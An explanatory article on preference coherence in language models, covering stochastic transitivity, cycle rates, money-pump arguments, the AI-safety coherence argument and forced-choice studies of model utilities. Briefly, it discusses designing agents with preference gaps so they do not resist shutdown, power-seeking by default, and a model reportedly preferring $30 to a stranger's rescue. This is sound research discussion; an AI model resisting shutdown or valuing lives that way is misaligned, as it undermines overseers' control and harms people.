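# Preference coherence and intransitivity in language models

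## Preferences, rankings and cycles

Preference coherence is how well a chooser's separate choices fit into one ranking. Economists and philosophers developed the idea for people, psychologists have tested it on people and animals, and researchers now test it on large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. The failure that gets the most attention is the preference cycle, or intransitivity, in which the chooser takes A over B, B over C, and C over A, so that no ranking fits all three choices.

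Cycles matter in practice because people have begun to consider using models to rank cases. *Can LLMs Rank?* (Pokharel, Farabi and colleagues, 2026) studied models as judges of which homeless households should get housing first and which emergency patients a nurse should see first. If such a judge produces many cycles, a household's place in the queue depends on how the ranking method breaks them. Cycles also complicate claims about what a model values. *Utility Engineering* (Mazeika, Yin and colleagues, 2025) treats a model's pairwise choices as evidence of a value system, an interpretation that requires the choices to be coherent.

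### Rankings and utility functions

A preference relation describes how a chooser ranks pairs of options. For each pair it ranks, the chooser either prefers one option or is indifferent, meaning it ranks the two equally. The relation is complete if the chooser ranks every pair, and a pair it does not rank is a preferential gap. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) gives the example of a person who is asked whether it would be worse to lose the pyramids of Giza or the giant panda as a species, and has no answer.

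Gaps and indifference can produce the same behavior, but a small improvement to one option tends to distinguish them. Someone who is indifferent between two jobs will take whichever one offers an extra dollar in salary, while someone with a gap between them may still be unable to choose.

Transitivity requires that a chooser who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C. Theorists usually require indifference to be transitive too, which is a stronger condition than it seems. For example, a thousand cups of coffee could each contain one more grain of sugar than the one before. A drinker who cannot taste a single grain is indifferent between any two neighbouring cups, but may still clearly prefer the first cup to the last.

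A utility function assigns a number to each option, with higher numbers for preferred options. No utility function can represent a cycle of preferences. Suppose a chooser prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, and some function U represents these preferences. Then U(A) is greater than U(B), and U(B) is greater than U(C), so U(A) is greater than U(C). But the preference for C over A requires U(C) to be greater than U(A), which is a contradiction.

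Conversely, if the relation on a finite set of options is complete and transitive, a utility function exists. One way to build it is to assign each option the number of options it is at least as good as. Only the order of these numbers matters, so 3, 2, 1 and 300, 2, −5 represent the same preferences. Making their sizes meaningful requires further assumptions about choices between gambles, as in the von Neumann-Morgenstern theorem. That theorem and the money pump, a series of trades that loses money for a chooser with cyclic preferences, bear on why anyone should avoid cycles.

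Cycles can be longer than three, but researchers lose little by looking only at triples. Suppose a chooser takes A over B, B over C, C over D and D over A. If it takes C over A, then A, B and C form a cycle; if it takes A over C, then A, C and D do. The same argument shortens any longer cycle. *Transitivity in Inhomogeneous Random Tournaments* (Chatterjee and Bhattacharya, 2026) states that a full set of pairwise outcomes fits a ranking if and only if it contains no three-option cycle.

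### From single answers to choice probabilities

The definitions so far assume that a chooser always answers the same question the same way, but language models often don't. A model samples each token (a word or part of a word) from a probability distribution, so the same prompt can produce different answers. The answer can also depend on the prompt's wording. In *Benchmarking the Rationality of AI Decision Making Using the Transitivity Axiom*, Song, Jennings and Davis-Stober (2025) gave their models each choice between gambles with ten random seeds and in six formats, writing prizes as bare numbers, with the word "dollars" or with a dollar sign. Even these small changes in format could alter the output.

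Researchers usually measure a preference as a choice probability, which is the share of repeated trials, or of next-token probability, that goes to one option of a pair. The standard method is the forced choice, a prompt that shows two options and requires the model to name one. Mazeika and colleagues describe two states of the world and ask the model which it would prefer, telling it to answer with only "A" or "B". They also swap the two options and pool the answers, because a model may favour whichever option comes first. A change of choice caused only by the order of the options is called an option-order effect.

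Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober (2011), in *Transitivity of Preferences*, point out that forced choice leaves no room for indifference or a preferential gap, so the recorded choices are complete even if the underlying preferences are not. A 50–50 split is especially hard to interpret because it can come from either one. A model that always names the first-listed option will also split evenly once the researcher has pooled the two orders.

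When choices are probabilistic, transitivity must be redefined, and this can be done in more than one way. Weak stochastic transitivity requires that if A beats B and B beats C, each at least half the time, then A beats C at least half the time. Under the same conditions, strong stochastic transitivity requires that the rate at which A beats C be at least as high as the larger of the other two rates. The table shows whether three sets of choice probabilities meet each requirement. Its last column gives the chance of a cycle if a researcher asks the chooser about each of the three pairs once.

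| A over B | B over C | A over C | Weak form | Strong form | Chance of a cycle in one pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.8 | passes | passes | 17% |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.7 | passes | fails | 25% |
| 2/3 | 2/3 | 1/3 | fails | fails | 33% |

Song and colleagues note that the weak form holds exactly when some utility function gives A at least as high a number as B whenever the chooser picks A over B at least half the time. It is thus ordinary transitivity applied to majority choices, regardless of how large the majorities are.

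A chooser can fail the weak form without having cyclic preferences on any one occasion. The last two rows of the table come from an example by Regenwetter and colleagues. An academic teaches in a different building on each of three days, and always agrees to meet a student at whichever of two proposed places is nearer. From nearest to farthest, the places rank A, B, C on Monday; B, C, A on Wednesday; and C, A, B on Friday. Every choice follows that day's ranking, yet over many weeks the academic chooses A over B, B over C and C over A, each two-thirds of the time.

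The middle row looks more orderly, but no mixture of rankings, in any proportions, can produce it. If the chooser ranks B above A 10% of the time and C above B 10% of the time, it can rank C above A at most 20% of the time, and the row has 30%. In general, P(A over B) + P(B over C) − P(A over C) must not exceed 1, however the three options are labelled. The academic's choices give exactly 1, which the condition allows, while the middle row gives 1.1. A set of choices can satisfy weak stochastic transitivity and fail this mixture condition, or the reverse.

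### The chance level for cycles

A cycle rate is the share of triples of options that form a cycle, and it needs a baseline. A chooser who decides each pair by tossing a coin would produce cycles in 25% of triples on average. Three options make three pairs, each with two possible outcomes, so there are 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 equally likely patterns. Six of these correspond to the six possible rankings of three options. The other two are cycles: A over B, B over C and C over A, and the same cycle in reverse. *Testing transitivity of preferences on two-alternative forced choice data* (Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober, 2010) gives the same count of six transitive patterns out of eight.

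The figure stays at 25% on average however many options there are, because it applies to each triple separately. It also applies to a model that chooses only by position. If a model always picks the first-listed option and sees each pair once in a random order, its choices are equivalent to coin tosses.

The maximum share of triples that can be cycles does depend on the number of options. The largest possible number of cycles among n options is n(n² − 1)/24 if n is odd and n(n² − 4)/24 if n is even. Three options form only one triple, so the maximum share is 100%. Five options form ten triples, of which at most five can be cycles. With 100 options the maximum is 25.8%, and Pokharel and colleagues show that it keeps falling towards a quarter. Coin tossing therefore produces nearly as many cycles as possible when there are many options. A common summary score, the Kendall-Smith coefficient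 of consistency, is one minus the ratio of the number of cycles to the largest possible number. It is 1 for a perfect ranking and close to 0 for coin tossing among many options.

For choosers between these extremes, Rubinstein and Segal (2012), in *On the likelihood of cyclic comparisons*, give the probability that three independent choices form a cycle:

P(A over B) × P(B over C) × P(C over A) + P(A over C) × P(C over B) × P(B over A)

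When every probability is one half, the formula gives 1/8 + 1/8, which is the same 25% as before. The last column of the table above comes from the same formula. It shows that a chooser that satisfies even the strong form can produce a cycle in 17% of passes purely because its choices are noisy, so a cycle in single-pass data may be only noise. Repeating each question and counting cycles among the majority choices removes much of this noise, but not for the coin tosser, whose majorities are also random. The coin tosser passes both forms of stochastic transitivity because all its probabilities equal one half, so a high cycle rate is a separate finding from a failure of stochastic transitivity.

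Rubinstein and Segal conclude that a small number of cycles does not prove that a chooser has a fixed ranking and makes occasional mistakes, because some procedures that use no ranking also produce few. The number of cycles does not measure how far the choices are from a ranking, either. In an example from Regenwetter and colleagues, a chooser prefers the larger of any two integers from 0 to 101, with one exception. If the exception is choosing 0 over 2, there is one cycle, but if it is choosing 0 over 101, there are 100.

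### Two models of noisy choice

Researchers can fit a statistical model instead of counting cycles. The model gives each option a score and treats inconsistency as noise around the scores. Studies of language models often use one of two such statistical models.

The Bradley-Terry model makes the probability of choosing option i over option j a logistic function of the difference between their scores s(i) and s(j):

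P(i over j) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(s(i) − s(j))))

Two options with equal scores each win half the time. If A, B and C have scores 2, 1 and 0, then A beats B 73% of the time, B beats C 73% of the time, and A beats C 88% of the time. The gap between A and C is the sum of the other two gaps, so the model always satisfies strong stochastic transitivity.

The Thurstone model makes each option's utility a normal random variable. On each occasion the chooser in effect draws one value for each option and picks the higher. In the version that Mazeika and colleagues use, option i has its own mean μ(i) and variance σ²(i), the draws are independent, and

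P(i over j) = Φ( (μ(i) − μ(j)) / √(σ²(i) + σ²(j)) )

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. The option with the higher mean always wins at least half the time, so the weak form holds. Whether the strong form holds depends on the variances. If all of them are equal, it does. But let A, B and C have means 2, 1 and 0, give A and B a variance of 0.5 each, and give C a variance of 15.5. Then A beats B 84% of the time, B beats C 60% of the time, and A beats C only 69% of the time. The noise in C's utility drags every comparison with C back towards one half.

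*Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (Chawla, Thompson and Young, 2026) uses the strong form to test whether a model's choices come from one ranking plus noise. It states that all random utility models, including Thurstone's, satisfy the strong form. That is correct under the paper's definition, in which every option's noise comes from the same distribution, but not for the unequal-variance version. A model that violates the strong form could therefore still have a single ranking in which some options are noisier than others. An intermediate condition, moderate stochastic transitivity, partly resolves this ambiguity. As *Is Complexity the Problem?* (2026) defines it, A must beat C more often than the smaller of the rates at which A beats B and B beats C, unless all three rates are equal. The 84, 60 and 69% example meets this condition, but the middle row of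 the earlier table does not, and no choice of means and variances in the independent Thurstone model can reproduce that row.

### What counts as a preference

Stated preferences are a chooser's answers to questions about what it would prefer. Revealed preferences are what an observer infers from choices the chooser has to carry out. Mazeika and colleagues rely mainly on stated preferences. Their options include "You receive a pet parrot" and "AIs gain the legal right to own property", and nothing happens to the model or to anyone else after it names one. To reveal its preferences, a model would have to do the task it picks, for example, or spend a budget that isn't refilled. Answering a forced-choice prompt is also behaviour, but nothing follows from the answer. A model might rank options one way when asked and another way when it has to act, so a cycle in its stated preferences is at most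 indirect evidence of a cycle in its actions.

Some studies apply the same methods to questions that are not about preference in the everyday sense. Chawla and colleagues ask which of two jokes is funnier and which of two cities has more people. A cycle among the cities means that at least one answer is false, but a cycle among the jokes might not, because there may be no correct ranking of jokes by how funny they are.

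In all of this work, "preference" means a pattern of choice. The economist Paul Samuelson proposed defining people's preferences this way in 1938, without reference to mental states, but most economists did not follow him, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. Research on language models usually uses this narrow definition. When Chawla and colleagues attribute preferences to a model, they mean only that its behaviour looks as if preference orderings had generated it. Song and colleagues study the structure of models' outputs without assuming that models reason as people do. In this sense, a model can have coherent or cyclic preferences whether or not it experiences anything.

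## What the coherence theorems prove

In the 1940s the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern proved that a chooser whose preferences between lotteries satisfy four axioms ranks those lotteries by expected utility. A lottery is a probability distribution over outcomes, and its expected utility is the probability-weighted average of the outcomes' utilities. Writers on AI safety often call this result a coherence theorem. It does not show that a capable agent will be free of cyclic preferences, though some of these writers have read it that way. The arguments that come closest to showing this are about trading, and they rely on further assumptions.

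### The von Neumann-Morgenstern theorem

Completeness rules out preferential gaps between lotteries. Someone violates it if they cannot rank a one-in-ten chance of a job abroad against a one-in-ten chance of a year off work, even when one of them comes with an extra dollar.

Transitivity applies to lotteries as well as to sure outcomes. Suppose ticket A has a 40% chance of paying $50, ticket B a 45% chance of paying $45, and ticket C a 50% chance of paying $40. A person who ignores five-point differences in probability and chooses the larger prize prefers A to B and B to C. The chances for A and C differ by ten points. If that difference is large enough to make the person choose the better chance instead, they prefer C to A, and their preferences form a cycle.

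Independence requires that a preference between two lotteries not change when the same chance of some third lottery is mixed into both. *Money-Pump Arguments* (Gustafsson, 2022) gives the example of someone who prefers $1 million for sure to a one-in-two chance of $3 million, but prefers a one-in-three chance of $3 million to a two-in-three chance of $1 million. The second pair is the first with a one-in-three chance of nothing mixed into both options, so the switch violates independence.

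Continuity rules out outcomes that are infinitely better or worse than others. In another of Gustafsson's examples, a person prefers two candy bars to one, and one candy bar to sudden death, but would not accept any risk of death to get the second bar. This violates the axiom, which requires that some risk be small enough to accept and some risk be large enough to refuse.

According to the theorem, preferences over lotteries satisfy all four axioms if and only if there is a function u such that, for all lotteries X and Y,

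X is at least as preferred as Y if and only if Σ p(o in X) · u(o) ≥ Σ p(o in Y) · u(o)

where each sum runs over the possible outcomes o. The lotteries also fix the scale of u, apart from its zero and its unit. Set the utility of $0 at 0 and that of $3 million at 1. If the chooser is indifferent between $1 million for sure and an 80% chance of $3 million, then $1 million has a utility of 0.8. A two-in-three chance of $1 million is then worth 0.53 and a one-in-three chance of $3 million is worth 0.33, so the chooser must prefer the chance of $1 million.

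This is a representation theorem, which gives the exact conditions under which a certain kind of function can describe a set of preferences. Neither the axioms nor the conclusion involves trades, money, time or an opponent. If a chooser violates an axiom, no expected-utility function fits their preferences, but the theorem does not establish whether they will ever lose anything.

### A money pump, trade by trade

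The argument that cyclic preferences are costly comes from money pumps. In Gustafsson's example, set in 1955, a dean offers a new professor three contracts. Contract A is a full professorship at $5,000, B an associate professorship at $5,500 and C an assistant professorship at $6,000. The professor prefers A to B and B to C, because each step up in rank costs only $500 in salary, but prefers C to A, because $1,000 is a lot of money. The professor starts with A, and the dean charges $20 for each exchange of contracts.

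| Trade | Gives up | Receives | Why the professor accepts | Total paid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A and $20 | C | $1,000 more in salary | $20 |
| 2 | C and $20 | B | A higher rank for $500 less | $40 |
| 3 | B and $20 | A | A higher rank for $500 less | $60 |

The professor again has contract A, is $60 poorer, and still prefers C. The dean can start over.

Each preference has to be strong enough that the chooser will still trade when charged the fee. Gustafsson assumes that anyone who strictly prefers X to Y would give up at least some small amount to have X instead of Y. Without that assumption, a chooser could avoid the money pump by never being willing to pay for anything.

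### A chooser who sees the trades coming

The professor lost money by looking at one trade at a time. Suppose the dean announces the whole sequence in advance: C for A at no charge, then B for C at no charge, then A for B at $20. A professor with foresight reasons backwards from the last trade. If they held B, they would pay $20 for A, so trading C for B would leave them with A and $20 less. They prefer C to that, so they accept the first trade, refuse the second, and leave with C, having paid nothing.

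Gustafsson accepts that this version of the pump fails against someone with foresight. An exploiter who knows more than the victim can take money even from perfectly rational people, so a convincing pump has to work on someone who knows every offer in advance. Gustafsson and Rabinowicz (2020) set out to build one in *A Simpler, More Compelling Money Pump with Foresight*. In the version in Gustafsson's book, the Upfront Money Pump, the victim pays first. It would work as follows in the dean's office.

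| Offer | If the professor accepts | If the professor refuses | What a professor with foresight does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Keeps A, pays $20, and the meeting ends | The dean makes offer 2 | Pays, preferring A minus $20 to B |
| 2 | Gets B, and the meeting ends | The dean makes offer 3 | Would take B, because refusing leads to C |
| 3 | Gets C | Keeps A and pays nothing | Would take C |

The professor could have kept A for free by refusing all three offers. But they know they would accept the last one, so paying $20 seems worthwhile. If the professor's preferences stay the same when every option improves by a penny, a longer chain of offers can extract more than $1 million.

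An alternative design repeats any offer that the chooser turns down. It also works against choosers with foresight, but only if they trust themselves to act rationally even after they have acted irrationally, and it is hard to see why rationality would require that trust. The Upfront Money Pump does not need this assumption because the recommended choice ends the dealing at once.

The professor might instead resolve at the start to refuse every offer and then stick to that plan. Gustafsson replies that at the last offer this means keeping A while preferring C, and that the reasons for adopting the plan no longer count by then. If the professor revises their preferences to fit the plan, they avoid the money pump only by giving up their cyclic preferences, which is what the argument was meant to show they should do.

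Pumps also work against some preferences that contain no cycle. Suppose someone prefers $1 million for sure to an even chance of $3 million, but prefers a one-in-three chance of $3 million to a two-in-three chance of $1 million. They hold a ticket with a two-in-three chance of reaching an even gamble on $3 million. They know that if they reach the gamble, someone will offer them $1 million instead and they will accept. This would turn the ticket into a two-in-three chance of $1 million, which they now like less. So they pay a small fee to prevent the later offer, even though they could have kept the ticket for free and refused the $1 million.

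In *Money pumps for agents who are ambiguity-averse or ambiguity-seeking*, Elga and Gustafsson (2026) build a similar pump against agents who prefer bets with known odds to bets with unknown odds. Such an agent can foresee that learning the answer to some question will reverse its preference between two bets, whatever the answer is, so it pays a small penalty to avoid learning it. Elga and Gustafsson caution that exploitability is a sign of irrationality only if suitable coherent preferences are safe from pumps, and that many objections to inferring irrationality from exploitability still need answers.

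The money pump argument against cyclic preferences assumes that it is irrational to pay for something one knew one could have kept for free, and that a choice should depend only on the options still available. It also assumes that if preferences would force such a mistake in even one possible situation, they are irrational in every situation. Because of this last premise, the argument does not depend on anyone ever meeting the dean. Gustafsson says explicitly that the argument is not meant to show that acyclic preferences are useful or that cyclic ones are likely to do harm.

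### From exploitation to utility maximisation

The argument in AI safety is about what capable systems will be like, so it needs more than the theorems. Its first premise is that, according to coherence theorems, an agent whose choices do not fit expected utility is liable to follow dominated strategies. A strategy is dominated if another is better in some respect that the agent cares about and worse in none. The second premise is that sufficiently capable agents will not follow dominated strategies, because developers and competition will remove such obvious waste. The conclusion is that capable agents will behave as if they maximised expected utility.

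Arbital's *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* is one of the main statements of this line of thought. To explain why an artificial intelligence would care about a formalism that is popular among academics, it gives cases in which incoherent choosers defeat their own purposes. In one, a diner with cyclic preferences over pizza toppings pays a penny and ends up with the slice they started with. *Math for AI safety* (2026), an introduction for mathematicians, still uses the argument, offering the von Neumann-Morgenstern theorem and the cycle pump as part of the reason to expect agents to maximise expected utility. Other work starts from that conclusion. For example, *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) assumes that its agent maximises expected utility and describes this as the standard assumption in the relevant literatures.

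The philosopher Elliott Thornley objects that none of the theorems cited proves what the argument needs. The von Neumann-Morgenstern theorem gives conditions under which preferences can be represented as maximizing expected utility, and does not involve dominated strategies. Savage's theorem derives the chooser's probabilities as well as the utilities, but it too only gives conditions for a representation. Dutch book arguments show that certain degrees of belief expose a person to sure losses from bets, but they don't restrict the person's preferences. The complete class theorem does concern dominated policies, but it assumes that preferences are complete and transitive.

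Money-pump arguments reach the right kind of conclusion, but they are not theorems about all agents because they depend on contestable premises about rational choice. Thornley's case against those premises centres on completeness.

### Completeness as the weak point

Completeness requires more than choosing something when forced to, because an agent can pick one option without ranking it at least as high as the other. *Why Not Subagents?*, by John Wentworth and David Lorell, uses another pizza example to show why a missing ranking matters. Someone prefers pepperoni to mushroom and has no preference between anchovy and either of them. If no preference meant equal utility, anchovy would have the same utility as both mushroom and pepperoni, so those two would have equal utility, contradicting the person's preference for pepperoni.

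The simplest money pump against a chooser with a preference gap is weak. Suppose someone has a teaching job and cannot rank it against a law job, even if either job came with a fee of a few dollars. An exploiter offers to swap teaching for law, and then law for teaching minus $1. The chooser may accept both offers and end up a dollar poorer, but can refuse either one without going against a preference, which a chooser with cyclic preferences cannot do. *Absolutist AI* (2023) likewise concedes that agents with gaps may pursue dominated strategies, but that no one can show they must.

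Gustafsson therefore builds a stronger pump, the Precaution Money Pump. Here it is with the two jobs and small fees.

| Offer | If the chooser accepts | If the chooser refuses |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Teaching minus $1 | Offer 2 |
| 2 | Teaching minus $2 | Offer 3 |
| 3 | Law | Offer 4 |
| 4 | Law minus $1 | Teaching, with nothing paid |

At offer 4 the chooser cannot rank the options, so they might take either. Refusing offer 3 therefore risks ending with law minus $1 and cannot lead to anything they prefer to law, so a cautious chooser would accept law. This makes offer 2 a choice between teaching minus $2 and law, and they might take either. Refusing offer 1 therefore risks ending with teaching minus $2 and cannot lead to anything they prefer to teaching minus $1. The cautious chooser accepts offer 1 and pays the dollar, although refusing all four offers would have cost nothing.

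The pump works only on choosers who cannot count on their own later choices. A chooser who remembers which options they have turned down can avoid it by never taking anything worse than one of them. After refusing to pay $1, this chooser will not pay $2, and after refusing law, they will not take law minus $1. They can therefore refuse safely and end with teaching or law without paying anything. They never have to act against a preference, because each option they rule out is either worse than the one they take or unranked against it.

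Petersen's *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* (2023) turns this idea into a general rule called Dynamic Strong Maximality. It builds on a rule from Bradley's *A Note on Incompleteness, Transitivity and Suzumura Consistency* (2015), which eliminates every option that the agent likes less than another, and then any remaining option that the agent regards as equal to one already eliminated. Petersen applies this to whole plans and adds a tie-breaker: among the plans that are acceptable now, the agent picks one that was not worse than any of the others at an earlier point. Petersen proves that an agent following this rule never accepts a sure loss or passes up a sure gain. The proofs cover both certain and uncertain outcomes, but they require that the agent's preferences contain no cycle that includes a strict preference.

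Gustafsson had already rejected the idea that a rational chooser must stick to an earlier plan whenever they do not prefer to abandon it. At offer 4, the law job without a fee is no longer available, and having refused it earlier should not affect the choice. If the chooser does not prefer teaching to law minus $1, it is hard to see why taking law minus $1 would be irrational. This is a fair point about what rationality requires, but the AI safety argument is a forecast, and an agent could follow a rule like Petersen's whether or not rationality requires it. Nobody can money-pump such an agent by exploiting the gaps in its preferences, so the pumps give little reason to expect capable agents to have complete preferences.

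An agent following the rule might also fill the gaps in its preferences as it goes, and so come to act as if it had complete preferences. This matters to Petersen because Thornley has proposed using gaps to build agents that let people shut them down. Such an agent would have no preference between being shut down sooner or later, and so no reason to use resources to influence the decision. Petersen replies by distinguishing what an agent picks from what it was permitted to pick. A mule that cannot rank hay against water will walk towards one of them. An observer can then predict where it will stop, but the mule has not acquired a preference for that option. Petersen also proves that, for agents that meet unforeseen options, the number of mutually incomparable options limits how far the gaps can close.

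The arguments for the other axioms also depend heavily on completeness. In *Money Pumps, Incompleteness, and Indeterminacy*, Gustafsson argues that the money-pump argument for transitivity fails if it can be rational to have incomplete preferences. For example, someone could prefer A to B and B to C but be unable to rank A against C, which violates transitivity without producing a cycle. *Absolutist AI* overgeneralizes by treating completeness as a necessary assumption of the other money-pump arguments in general. The table lists the assumptions that Gustafsson's arguments in the 2022 book require.

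| Requirement | Kind of argument | Relies on completeness? |
|---|---|---|
| No cycles of strict preference | Money pump | No |
| Completeness | Money pump, with a rule of caution about later choices | It is the conclusion |
| Transitivity | Money pump | Yes |
| Independence, ruling out outright reversals | Money pump | No |
| Independence, in the stronger form the theorem needs | Money pump | Yes |
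| Continuity | Near-pump | Yes |

The argument for continuity is only a near-pump because the exploiter has to give something in return. The person with the candy bars would pay a fixed sum to remove a risk of death, however small, so the exploiter can collect that sum for a tiny reduction in risk.

### The costs of coherence, and how little it says

Even a sound money-pump argument would not settle whether an agent gains by becoming coherent. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) reports Adam Bales's 2023 argument that behaving as an expected-utility maximiser can have considerable drawbacks and only limited benefits. The benefits are limited because money-pumping an agent requires someone who knows its preferences, wants to exploit them and has the goods to trade. Someone who wants to take advantage of an agent can usually lie to it, threaten it or use information it lacks, and coherent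 preferences protect against none of these.

Removing preference cycles takes effort that could go towards better forecasting or planning. Coherence also takes computation. According to *Math for AI safety*, a serious drawback of the classical picture is that agents would have to update their beliefs perfectly and search an exponentially large space of possible futures. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* concludes that maximising expected utility is not always the best use of limited resources.

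An agent may also have its own reasons not to remove a cycle. Suppose an AI system that prefers A to B, B to C and C to A is training a successor. To make the successor coherent, the system has to drop or reverse one of the three preferences. If the successor prefers A to C, it will sometimes pay to replace C with A, even though the original system prefers C.

Competition does not always remove cycles. If a company's three directors rank three plans in the orders XYZ, YZX and ZXY, a majority of the board prefers X to Y, Y to Z and Z to X. Boards still vote by majority despite strong commercial pressure, presumably because the cycles seldom do much harm or because voting has other advantages. This is only an analogy, but it counts against the assumption that pressure to perform must eliminate every exploitable pattern.

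Coherence also doesn't determine what an agent values. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* notes that maximising expected utility is compatible with any ranking of final outcomes. An agent could coherently want to cure diseases, to collect stamps or to be switched off. And if nothing restricts how an observer describes the outcomes, any behaviour can be described as maximising some utility function. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* gives the example of an "agent" that does nothing, which maximises a utility function that favours doing nothing. Even the professor who paid $60 can be described as maximising a utility function that assigns the highest value to holding C after the first trade, B after the second and A after the third.

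Gustafsson prevents this by counting two outcomes as different only if a rational person could care about the difference. Studies of language models need a similar rule. If a model picks A over B, B over C and C over A, its choices form a cycle only when A is the same option in both of its comparisons. If "A when the alternative is B" and "A when the alternative is C" count as different options, there is no cycle, but the choices also no longer support any prediction about what the model will do next.

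### What to expect of a language model

The arguments against strict cycles in a model's preferences are stronger than the arguments against gaps, which are pairs of options the model cannot rank. The money-pump argument against cycles does not assume completeness, and it works even against an agent that knows every offer in advance. Petersen's rule protects agents with gaps from money pumps, but it does not protect agents with cycles. A model that cannot rank two options, even after one of them is slightly improved, may not be making a mistake.

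Forced-choice prompts tend to hide this difference, because a model that picks at random wherever it has a gap will produce cycles at the chance rate without strictly preferring anything. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) raises a similar problem with the human judgements used to align models, since people comparing two answers must generally state a preference and cannot say that the answers are incomparable. A pump can exploit a recorded cycle only if the model would give something up at each step, and a bare choice between two options does not show that it would.

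The theorems and money pumps also don't predict how often models will have cyclic preferences. A chatbot that only states its preferences makes no trades, so it loses nothing if they are cyclic. Training is more likely than trading to remove its cycles. *Math for AI safety* points out that reinforcement learning, the dominant way of training AI agents, scores actions with a numerical reward and so builds in an explicit objective. This is some reason to expect coherent choices in the tasks that the reward covers, but a much weaker reason to expect them when a researcher asks the same model to compare unrelated things, such as a pet parrot and property rights for AIs.

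*Absolutist AI*, which discusses systems that treat certain constraints as absolute, argues that the pressure to maximise expected value disappears if the reward depends on something other than the value of outcomes. According to *Math for AI safety*, a theory that could predict an agent's effective utility function from its training would be an important advance. Without such a theory, we can only find out by experiment whether models satisfy the axioms when they choose between lotteries, and whether their choices let someone take money from them.

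## Counting cycles in forced choices

Most researchers who look for preference cycles in a language model give it forced choices between short texts and count how many triples of options form a cycle. Two groups published such tests in February 2025 and found few cycles. Studies from 2026 complicate that result by showing that many models change their answer when the two options swap places, and that the cycle rate depends on how researchers treat those answers.

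### A forerunner with gambles

Song and colleagues took their five sets of gambles from experiments on people, including three sets that the psychologist Amos Tversky used in 1969 to test for cycles. Each set has five gambles, and in most sets the prize shrinks as the chance of winning grows, for example from a 7/24 chance of $5.00 to an 11/24 chance of $4.00.

The researchers gave the gambles to ten versions of Meta's Llama 2 and Llama 3. Five were base models, which only continue a text, and five were chat or instruct models, which Meta had trained further to answer users. Some base models produced rambling text instead of a choice, so the researchers made every model complete the phrase "I choose Gamble" with a single token. They presented each pair in both orders, in six formats and with ten random seeds, which produced 60,000 answers in all.

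For each model, set and format, the researchers pooled the two orders, which gave 20 answers per pair, and calculated two Bayes factors. A Bayes factor is the ratio between the probabilities of the data under two hypotheses. One compared weak stochastic transitivity with an unrestricted hypothesis, which allows any choice probabilities, and the other compared a mixture of rankings with the same unrestricted hypothesis. The researchers counted a violation when the ratio fell below 0.316, which means the data were at least three times as probable under the unrestricted hypothesis. This happened in 11 of 600 cases, ten of them violations of the mixture condition. All 11 came from chat or instruct models, including seven from Llama 3 8B Instruct. Six of the 11 occurred in the one format that combined percentages with a dollar sign.

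Pooling makes this a lenient test. If a model always names the first gamble, its pooled choices split evenly on every pair, which satisfies the mixture condition. The Bayes factor would therefore favour a mixture of rankings even though the model had ignored the gambles. Song and colleagues found that the mixture described the base models best, but choosing by position would produce the same result.

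### From 500 outcomes to a cycle rate

Mazeika and colleagues replaced the gambles with 500 short descriptions of events, from "You receive a kayak" to an asteroid impact that devastates the Earth. They tested 18 open models and five proprietary ones, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Their procedure has six steps.

1. Put two outcomes into the forced-choice prompt and ask the model ten times, sampling from its unaltered probabilities.
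2. Swap the two outcomes and ask again.
3. Pool the answers. If the kayak wins 14 of 20 times against $10, its choice probability is 0.7.
4. Choose the next pairs. The 500 outcomes make 124,750 pairs, too many to ask about, so the researchers start with random pairs and then favour those whose estimated utilities are close and whose outcomes have had few comparisons.
5. Fit a Thurstone model and test how well it predicts choices it was not fitted to.
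6. Draw random triples and calculate the probability of a cycle.

The lead author later put the budget at about 2n log n pairs for n outcomes. With natural logarithms, that is roughly 6,200 pairs, or 5% of the total.

The probability of a cycle falls steeply as models improve on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, and drops below 1% for the largest models, compared with 25% for random choices. Larger models also favor one option in each pair more strongly, and the fitted utilities predict their remaining choices better. The researchers also estimated the utilities from models' internal activations using a linear formula, and these estimates were more accurate for larger models.

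The rankings also changed little when the question was presented differently. For GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, the fitted utilities correlated strongly across seven languages and across prompts with typing errors, different wording or different option labels. They stayed stable when the question came after long software-engineering logs. The group used the same method to estimate utilities for its lottery tests and retraining experiment, so a flaw in the method would affect those too.

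The cycle rate may fall with model size because larger models have more orderly preferences, or only because they are better at answering this kind of prompt. A small model that answers at random or by position will produce cycles at close to the chance rate even if it has no circular preferences. Some readers proposed the second explanation when the results came out. Others replied that it does not explain why the internal estimates improve with size, though a larger model also has more activations from which to pick the best estimate.

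### Objections to the forced choice

Critics argued that a forced answer need not express a preference. A person might think the question makes no sense and name an option only because they had to. Their answer would then be weak evidence of what they would do if the choice were real. Supporters of the study replied that arbitrary answers would not be so consistent with one another, and the lead author added that a random utility model represents indifference as an even split. This is a good reply to the charge that the answers are arbitrary, but it does not show that the same ranking would guide the model elsewhere.

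Mazeika and colleagues have some evidence on that point from questions with free-form answers, such as which painting the model would save from a fire at a particular museum. The largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60% of the time. But the choices were hypothetical, so this still compares one kind of stated preference with another.

Another objection was that a model may treat the options as two pieces of news and not as two things it could bring about, because the prompt calls them observations about the state of the world. One critic reran parts of the study and asked GPT-4o-mini to choose between a stranger's rescue from terminal illness and $30 for itself. It gave the money a 68% probability, and one of its explanations was that the rescue came with too little context about its wider effects. The answer is less shocking if the model was choosing between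 news items, because people recover from illness every day but rarely receive $30 unexpectedly.

The critic then added to each option a statement of what would happen to the people it left out. With the new wording, the values that GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini placed on lives varied much less by religion or nationality. The lead author replied that the study was meant to compare the states of the world that such news implies, and that the new wording describes different states. The lead author also reported that GPT-4o-mini chose the rescue over the $30 more than 95% of the time in a repeat test, and that sums of money ranked near the bottom in the full experiment.

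The critic found coherent choices within each wording, so neither side's results challenge the low cycle rate. But the results do cast doubt on whether the fitted numbers show how much a model would value a life when its decision had consequences.

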